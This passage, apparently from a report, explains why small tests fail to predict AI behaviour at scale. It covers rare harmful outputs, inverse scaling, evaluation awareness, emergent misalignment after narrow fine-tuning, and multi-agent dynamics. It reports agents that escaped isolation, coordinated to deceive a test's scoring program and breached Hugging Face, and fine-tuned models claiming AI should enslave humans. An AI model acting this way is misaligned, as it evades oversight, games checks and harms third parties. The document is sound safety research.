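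A simpler explanation for some of the jumps in ability is that larger models may be predictably better at using examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. Many apparently separate abilities could then improve together because they all depend on these two skills.

The evidence for internal reorganisation is still limited. One popular candidate is double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues reject it because simple statistical methods such as linear regression can show the same pattern. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In that work, the pattern of learned weights in a type of network mostly used for images changed qualitatively at the peak of the error.

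Havlík, by contrast, argues that language models' abilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from cooperation among many simple units and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of each unit separately. By McKenzie's definition he is right, since no single unit can translate a sentence. But a small model's abilities are emergent in the same sense, so his argument doesn't explain why a particular ability appears at one size and not another.

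Krakauer's standard could be more useful for forecasting if researchers found that a model reorganises internally before its scores improve. They could then treat that change as a warning, like slower recovery in May's model of an ecosystem. In Guth and Ménard's example, however, the internal change happened at the same time as the turning point in the error, so it gave no warning.

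## Model behaviour that small tests miss

Users send a language model far more queries than its developers can test, so a test can miss a rare output even if the model doesn't change. A test can also mislead because developers ran it on a smaller model or before further training.

### Rare outputs

Suppose that every query has the same probability *p* of producing some harmful output, independently of the others. The chance that a single query does not produce it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *N* queries does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore:

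1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The average number of harmful outputs is *Np*. For an output with a probability of one in ten million, the results are:

| Queries | Average number of harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Almost 100% |

Suppose a model produces a particular output once in every 10 million queries on average. A test of 10,000 queries would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, but over a billion queries the model would produce it about 100 times.

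The formula also shows that a test with no failures can't rule out rare ones. If 10,000 queries produce no harmful output, *p* could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass such a test 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 harmful outputs. To rule out a rate of one in ten million with 95 per cent confidence, developers would need about 30 million queries without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

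### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Real queries differ in risk, so Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. They estimate it by collecting many answers to the same query, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a specific harmful answer. Even a query that produces a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 has a measurable risk.

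If the queries have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

A few queries can account for most of the risk. Suppose 9,999 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour and one query has a 1 per cent chance. That one query contributes about 1,000 times as much risk as all the others combined.

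Jones and colleagues concentrate on the riskiest queries for this reason. They define *Q*(*n*) as the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, and found that it often follows a simple law:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*k*)

Jones and colleagues fit the two constants in their law, *A* and *k*, to the ten riskiest queries in a small sample and then extend the line. OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding scores has the same form, with compute in place of the number of queries.

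For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of one in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of one in ten. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

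The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. The average error over all the tests was a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to the whole sample, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they falsely reassure developers.

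In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own parameters elsewhere. They used 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer adds before a user's query. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the harmful option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no prompt in the small sample had made the model favour that option, compared with 18 points for the simpler method. The 5-point average therefore understates the error in the cases where developers most need a forecast.

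The experiments extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the sample size, because simulating billions of queries would cost too much. A forecast for a billion queries from a sample of 1,000 would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for it. Running more of the same kinds of test queries doesn't help with this problem, just as more laboratory batches below 380°F would not have shown T2's chemist the solvent reaction that began above 390°F.

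### When larger models did worse

Tests on a smaller model can also mislead engineers, because a tendency may reverse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organisers checked the 99 entries on models from several companies, including private models that the entrants could not use. They awarded eleven third prizes but no first or second prizes, partly because many entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world.

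The organisers also paid people to answer samples of the questions, and they agreed with the intended answers at least 98 per cent of the time. The larger models' mistakes had four likely causes:

- **Memorised text.** One prompt asked for a quotation ending in "heavy" and began "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose the familiar "fonder".
- **Imitation of human mistakes.** Larger models rejected a valid logical argument that people also often get wrong.
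- **An easier task inside the real one.** Given "A beagle is not a type of", larger models tended to choose "dog", as if the word "not" were missing.
- **Misleading examples.** A prompt showed ten bets in which every sensible bet won and every foolish one lost. Larger models then judged a foolish bet by its lucky result.

Several of these trends reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models before the contest's final report appeared. The largest PaLM model had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Scores fell with size and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four.

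The researchers suggest this happens because many of the tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. The table gives a made-up example with two answer choices, where a model solves the real task, does the distractor task instead, or guesses.

| Model size | Solves the real task | Falls for the distractor | Guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
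| Medium | 5% | 57% | 38% | 24% |
| Large | 30% | 63% | 7% | 34% |
| Very large | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The ability to solve the real task improves at every step, but the score halves before it recovers. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would forecast a further fall. Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally. The recovery was also often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest.

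The prompt also affected the results. On four tasks, performance had kept falling as models grew. When researchers added one solved example to the prompt, performance on these tasks either fell and then rose with model size or stayed flat. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on the logic task but did worse than chance on the altered quotations.

On one task, performance improved up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training and then got worse. The prompt told a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions they contained, such as "list the Seven Dwarves". The smallest models could not do the basic task, while the largest were good enough at following instructions that they followed the ones they had been told to ignore. A developer with only the smaller models would have seen steady improvement and no sign of this weakness.

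Larger models still sometimes do worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems where this happens, between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of each benchmark. Choosing problems because larger models fail on them will pick up some cases by chance and exaggerate the effect. But the pattern appeared in four model families, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Letting models reason for longer before answering can also make them less accurate, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks where this happens.

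### Recognising a test

A model that can tell tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave well only in tests. Researchers often measure this ability by checking whether the model's internal activity differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. A difference shows that the activity contains information about the kind of prompt, but not that this information affects the model's behaviour.

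Chaudhary and colleagues claimed in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) that evaluation awareness rises with model size according to a power law. They studied models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 example questions to find the average difference in each layer's activity between test and ordinary conditions, then checked how well this difference separated 400 new prompts. They said the law could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

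However, they left out a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, because its results did not follow the trend. They suspected that these models had been trained on some of the test material. The abstract gives a total of 15 models, but the paper and its appendix name only ten in the four families.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used a very similar method with more model sizes per family. The table shows his results for two families. A separation of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often a model was right when he asked it whether a prompt came from a test.

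| Family | Parameters | Best internal separation | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61.0% |
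| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 50.7% |

As model size increases, the separation in Qwen 2.5 rises, falls and partly recovers, while both measures fall steadily in Gemma 2. The Qwen models with the clearest internal separation did slightly worse than chance when asked, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

Manek's study is not an exact replication, because Chaudhary and colleagues used a later generation of Gemma, Gemma 3. But neither study found a steady rise in Qwen 2.5. Manek also checked for signs that the models had memorised the test and found none, which weakens the reason for excluding the family. The power law may describe the models that Chaudhary and colleagues kept, but it is not reliable for forecasting others.

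The cues that models use to detect tests may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports experiments on six models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The smaller models detected tests mainly from the prompt's format, while the larger ones often reasoned from the context. If that holds more widely, developers who disguise a test by changing its format may succeed with a small model and fail with a large one.

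*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case reported by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. The model had stated so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Training could matter as much as size. Chaudhary and colleagues studied only models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, and Manek also compared finished models. Their results therefore can't show when during training a model begins to distinguish tests from ordinary use, or whether further training would change that ability.

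### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Further training can change a model's behaviour far outside the task that developers meant to teach. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, and some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers.

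The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" and compared it with three other kinds of training. Training on secure code did not produce a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become harmful in the same broad way. These results suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

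The effect was almost absent in weaker models and rose to about 50 per cent of answers in GPT-4.1. That comparison is by ability, not number of parameters. Betley and colleagues also cite Turner and others, who fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were harmful, and the rate rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma.

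In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) attempted a larger replication. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same models on secure code. They gave each model 240 neutral sentences to complete, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the models scored when trained on insecure code. The other seven models, with up to 120 billion parameters, showed no reliable effect.

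| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67, or 0.90 with medical data instead. But the evidence for a threshold at 200 billion is weak. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was inconsistent although it is as large as the most affected model, and Turner's much smaller models became misaligned after training on bad advice. Any threshold must therefore depend on the training data as well as on size.

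The original eight questions also made the effect look stronger. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's group had picked them because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent instead of 20.

The two groups disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that showed no statistically significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task. Betley and colleagues had examined a model with 32 billion parameters and doubted that early stopping would work, because the model's coding continued to change while misalignment grew. The groups used different models and measures, which may explain the disagreement. A copy with no statistically significant misalignment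 could still have a small amount, and as the rare-event calculation shows, even a low rate matters when a model has many users.

### How much depends on the training data

Small differences in the training data can change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment, and about 40 safe examples seemed to correct it. The model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice could misalign the model again.

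Rao and colleagues also checked some internal warning signs that Turner's group had reported, including a sudden change in the direction training moved the model's parameters. These signs did not consistently coincide with misalignment. Judging answers by a fixed cut-off could also make a gradual change look sudden, as exact-match scoring does for abilities.

Training data doesn't have to look harmful to have this effect. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on crude jokes about bodily functions. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on the jokes. An earlier study had found 4 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. Developers who screen training data only for malicious content could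 therefore miss the cause.

Measuring only the overall rate of misbehaviour can also miss differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed widely in which kinds had increased. However, the researchers trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can give a different result.

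Some of these effects may be predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The clearest trend with size comes from a different kind of training, described in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), in which models learn from their own outputs over several rounds, with a cue such as the word "Excellent" added to the prompt. In the Qwen3 family, the change in compliance with harmful requests increased steadily with size, from a slight fall in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a rise of about 65 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. This is partly because the smaller models complied more often to begin with and had less room to get worse.

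### Trends in behaviour that nobody has measured

A smooth trend can still be a poor basis for forecasting. The relationship found by Jones and colleagues has the best support, because they used it to make forecasts and checked them against larger samples. The Qwen3 trend is regular, but it covers only one model family and one training method. Test recognition rose with size in some families and fell in another, and many of the inverse-scaling trends reversed as soon as researchers tried a larger model.

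Each of these trends also describes a behaviour that somebody had already decided to measure. Researchers need a rule for recognising the behaviour in an answer before they can calculate an elicitation probability, and they need scores for it from several models before they can fit a scaling trend. They could forecast perfectly how often a model writes insecure code and still not know what it says when someone asks how it would rule the world, because the two can vary separately.

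Betley and colleagues' results surprised even researchers in the field, and a standard safety test would probably have missed them. Their insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of misalignment in their own models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of such requests. The harmful answers came in response to harmless questions. A developer who tracked only refusals across a series of models could have seen a flat trend while these harmful answers became more common.

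## Many AI agents acting together

Developers usually test a language model one copy at a time, but many copies now work together as agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, giving it a task, a record of what has happened so far and often tools such as a web browser. Adding agents makes the system larger without changing the model, but engineers may be wrong to predict that the group will behave as a single agent did in testing.

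### How a population agrees on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of agents with the naming game, a simple model of how conventions form:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same list, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
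4. Each agent's next prompt includes the choices and scores from its last five interactions.

The names were single letters, and every agent in a population was a copy of the same model. The prompt didn't mention a population, and agents were rewarded only for agreeing within their pair.

In most of the experiments, 24 agents chose from ten letters. The researchers tried three versions of Meta's Llama and one of Anthropic's Claude, and with each model the whole population settled on one letter. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, after a similar number of rounds.

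The agents needed no leader, just as the walkers on the Millennium Bridge did not need to coordinate. Suppose 14 of 24 agents favour M and 10 favour Q. An agent that favours M has a 13 in 23 chance (57 per cent) of meeting another agent that does, while an agent that favours Q has only a 9 in 23 chance (39 per cent) of meeting another that favours Q. M therefore produces more matches, and more agents have a record of succeeding with it. Through this positive feedback, one letter soon takes over.

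### A bias that appears in the third round

Each model's populations favoured particular letters, although all the letters work equally well and should therefore win equally often. Sometimes a single agent had the same preference. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, most picked A in their first interaction, and populations settled on A. But Ashery and colleagues also found populations that favoured particular letters even when a single agent's first choice showed no preference.

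They traced one case with only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, consistent with no preference. In the second interaction, agents that had matched nearly always repeated their letter, and those that had not nearly always switched to their partner's. Averaged over the four possible histories, the share choosing M was 48.7 per cent, again consistent with no preference.

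In the third interaction it rose to 56.3 per cent. The table shows how likely an agent was to choose a letter after the same history with M and with Q.

| First two interactions | Chooses M next, if the letter is M | Chooses Q next, if the letter is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on the letter twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Failed with the other letter, then matched on this one | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on the letter, then failed with it | 15.9% | 6.4% |
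| Failed with the letter, then failed with the other one | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The agent treated M more favourably than Q in every row. The difference was largest after two failures, when an agent that had started with M usually went back to it, while one that had started with Q went back to Q less than half the time. Once slightly more agents choose M, the feedback widens M's lead.

Ashery and colleagues write that this collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That is true if researchers test only an agent's first choice. But the percentages in the table also describe a single agent, so someone could have found the bias by giving one agent different histories, without running a population. The surprise came from what the observer's model left out, as Rushby argued about traffic jams.

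### How many dissenters overturn a convention

The researchers then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. In comparable experiments with people, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the convention. With language models, the minority needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent (16 in 24), depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed minority.

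For most models, the researchers counted a minority as large enough only if it succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded with more time. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold, the share of the population a minority needs to succeed, can rise or fall as the population grows, before levelling off. A threshold measured with 24 agents may therefore be wrong for 1,000.

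The naming game leaves out most of what deployed agents do. The researchers paired agents at random, whereas real agents may deal repeatedly with the same few partners. Choosing Q instead of M has no consequences, and the researchers prompted the model to predict a player's next move rather than pursue its own goal. The experiments show that interaction between agents can create a preference, but not how often this happens in practice.

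### From two agents to ten thousand

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same game to study the effect of group size. They had four models choose between two words, such as "man" and "woman". Because an agent that remembers at most five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories, the researchers could record each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without running the models again.

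Larger populations settled on the same word more reliably because a small bias in each agent's choice is more likely to produce a majority when there are more agents. If each agent independently chooses M with a probability of 56.3 per cent, M wins a majority about 73 per cent of the time among 24 agents (counting a tie as half a win), 90 per cent among 100, and almost always among 1,000. In the simulations, the population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

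The preference could also reverse as the population grew. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". Testing one agent, or even a group of four, would not have revealed this.

For very large populations, the researchers replaced the simulation with an equation. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then:

rate of change of *x*ₖ = −*x*ₖ + Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

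The first term covers agents that leave memory *k* when they interact. The sum covers agents that enter it, where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The simulations matched this equation above a certain population size, but in smaller populations early chance events could still determine the winner.

In other settings, a larger group is less likely to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and García studied agents that could see the opinions of the whole group, and *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines their results. Let *m* be the group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone holds one view to 1 if everyone holds the other. The chance that an agent adopts the second view is:

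½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If all agents reconsider at once, their average opinion changes from *m* to tanh(*βm*). With a *β* of 1.5, a slight lean of 0.10 grows to 0.15, but with a *β* of 0.8 it shrinks to 0.08. Consensus therefore needs a *β* above 1. For Llama 3, *β* fell as the group grew and reached 1 at about 50 agents. For more capable models, this limit on group size was at least about 1,000.

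### What a test of one agent has to measure

Flint and colleagues predicted how large populations of agents would behave from the responses of a single agent. To do this, they had to record its response to every possible memory, and ordinary safety tests do nothing similar. Their method suggests that evaluating one agent can reveal outcomes of this kind, although Quadir writes in a university article on their work that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will. Quadir also notes that "misalignment" in this study means a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values.

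Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 1,000 agents, all copies of one small model. Each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too. Its decision depended on more than the proportion that had shared. An agent almost never shared the post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had, but shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A forecaster who measured only how agents respond to the proportion would miss this difference.

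Forecasts that ignored the number of contacts were wrong about how far posts spread, and the error was larger in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. When Baumann and Starnini measured one agent's response to each combination, they predicted the spread well, including the points at which it suddenly increased. They acknowledge that this is expected of agents that respond only to the information in their prompts. Their agents had no memory and never spoke to each other, so the number of situations to measure was manageable. Nobody could list every situation in advance for agents that exchange long messages and use tools.

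### Teams compared with single agents

Agents in a team usually have different jobs. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to one agent and to teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly studied. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for situations in which American regulators had acted against real companies. The other two tasks involved software for recommending news and for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In all 12 tasks, the choices that best met the business goal were also more harmful.

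Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work. Single agents also refused more tasks, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference.

Transcripts suggested two reasons for the gap. A manager agent divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails. As with computers that resend late packets, each agent could follow a reasonable rule for its own job and still contribute to a bad result. The gap did not depend strongly on how the researchers organised the team, including whether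 it had 3 agents or 16. The division of labour, which a single agent doesn't have, probably mattered more.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, gave different results. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

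On two of the three kinds of task, the newer model's teams behaved almost the same as a single agent. On news recommendations, teams and single agents improved by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in OpenAI's models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini were much less effective than a single agent because they often failed to send emails in the right format.

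A group is therefore not always worse than its members, but good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports that asking agents to review each other's work or giving them a group chat does not reliably remove the difference. The effect was more consistent in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which compared six models alone and in groups of two or three. After discussion, all six were more willing to accept direct harm to one person to benefit others.

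### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. Some found a way to communicate, and hundreds then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report.

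Each agent in the test was told to attack a practice program through one specified flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

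Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. Their main project was to deceive the program that scored the test, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how that program worked. They had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained them, and they were trying to get past that check. OpenAI had not set one up.

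According to OpenAI, the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents to that model and most of the rest to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Would one agent have done the same?

Agents with impossible tasks were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered each other, so testing a single agent on an impossible task could have revealed that tendency.

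Communication changed what the agents could achieve. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others. A lone agent would have had nothing to gain from this. Discoveries also spread quickly. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 per cent joined the attack soon after it began. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but argued that it would help their "peers".

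Having more agents could also have mattered without any cooperation, since it makes rare actions, like rare outputs, more likely to occur. But starting a message board was probably not rare in this case, because other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier, and OpenAI's researchers said these models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

Copies of one model also tend to respond alike. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson warns that misbehaviour prompted by what agents read may be correlated across copies. An argument that persuades one agent to join an attack could then persuade hundreds. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which may have made them more willing to accept assignments.

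The investigators could not determine how much each of these factors contributed, because that would require running the same test with agents that really were isolated, and they had no access to the main model. They analysed only agents that had used the message board, so their figures are weak evidence about the thousands that never found it. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

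OpenAI had evidence before the attack that its agents were not isolated. Its technical report describes unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. The company investigated the outage, paused some tests and made repairs, then restarted on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

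Like T2's early batches, these events did not show what the eventual accident would be. But even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, people could have seen that results from isolated agents might not apply to agents that could talk to each other. OpenAI could have checked whether its agents could still talk to each other before it launched tens of thousands of them.

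## What the cases share, where they differ, and which predictions worked

The table below compares twelve cases on four questions. Knowledge counts as available if somebody had published it or could have obtained it with the equipment of the time, even if the people responsible didn't have it.

| Case | What grew | Basis of the prediction | What broke it | Was the knowledge available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
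| T2's reactor, 2007 | Volume, about 9,270-fold | Laboratory batches, then successful full-scale ones | Heat release outran cooling and set off a second reaction | Yes, from published guidance and standard tests |
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940 | Slenderness, more than length | Theory of static loads, and earlier bridges | Wind added energy to the twisting | Partly: old collapses and wind tunnels, but no theory |
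| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Number of walkers | Single walkers on a still floor | Walkers added energy to the sway | Partly: earlier incidents, but no formula |
| Internet, 1986 | Traffic | Years of use with capacity to spare | Repeated packets filled the queues | Yes, in Nagle's memo of 1984 |
| Amazon's cloud, 2025 | Leases to renew at once | Normal operation | Requests expired before the manager finished them | Yes for this kind of failure, no for the trigger |
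| May's random systems | Number of parts | Belief that complexity brings stability | Disturbances spread faster than parts recovered | Yes, from simulations in 1970 and a formula in 1972 |
| The 84-tile lattice | Size of the lattice | All smaller lattices | A long pattern reached its end | Yes, in the rules, but not in smaller lattices |
| Advice on model size and data, 2020 | Training compute | Very small language models | Parameter counts and training settings distorted the small models' results | Partly: later researchers found the errors by ordinary methods |
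| Sudden abilities | Training compute | Small models' scores near zero | Scoring rules, loss thresholds and chance, in unknown proportions | Partly: other measurements showed a trend |
| Rare outputs | Number of queries | Tests of hundreds to thousands of queries | Volume | Yes, from simple probability |
| Harmful answers after training on insecure code | The model's ability, in some families | Tests with openly harmful requests | Narrow training changed answers to unrelated questions | No, as far as anyone has shown |
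| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Number of agents in contact | Assumption that agents were isolated | Agents shared work and discoveries | Partly: agents had communicated in May |

### How the predictions failed

Most of these failures involve at least one of five mechanisms:

- A quantity that is negligible at small size comes to dominate, as in the bridge failures that Sibly and Walker picked out of the 143 accidents they examined, according to Brady.
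- Feedback crosses a threshold, as it did in the reactor, both bridges, both networks and May's model.
- Rare events become common through volume, as with rare outputs.
- The system enters conditions that nobody has tested. Givaudan's reactor did this when its vent stuck shut.
- The small version is a poor guide because something distorts it more than it would distort a large one. Watt's model steam engine lost too much heat, and the smallest language models consisted mostly of embedding parameters.

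Several cases fit more than one description. At T2, heat that had escaped easily from a one-litre vessel built up in the full-size reactor, feedback drove the temperature higher, and the mixture reached a range that the chemist had never tested. Engineers need separate tests for heat output, loss of cooling and higher temperatures. At Tacoma, feedback amplified the wind-driven movement until it destroyed the bridge. Amazon's server manager contained a feedback loop and was also recovering from an interruption longer than its engineers' procedures covered.

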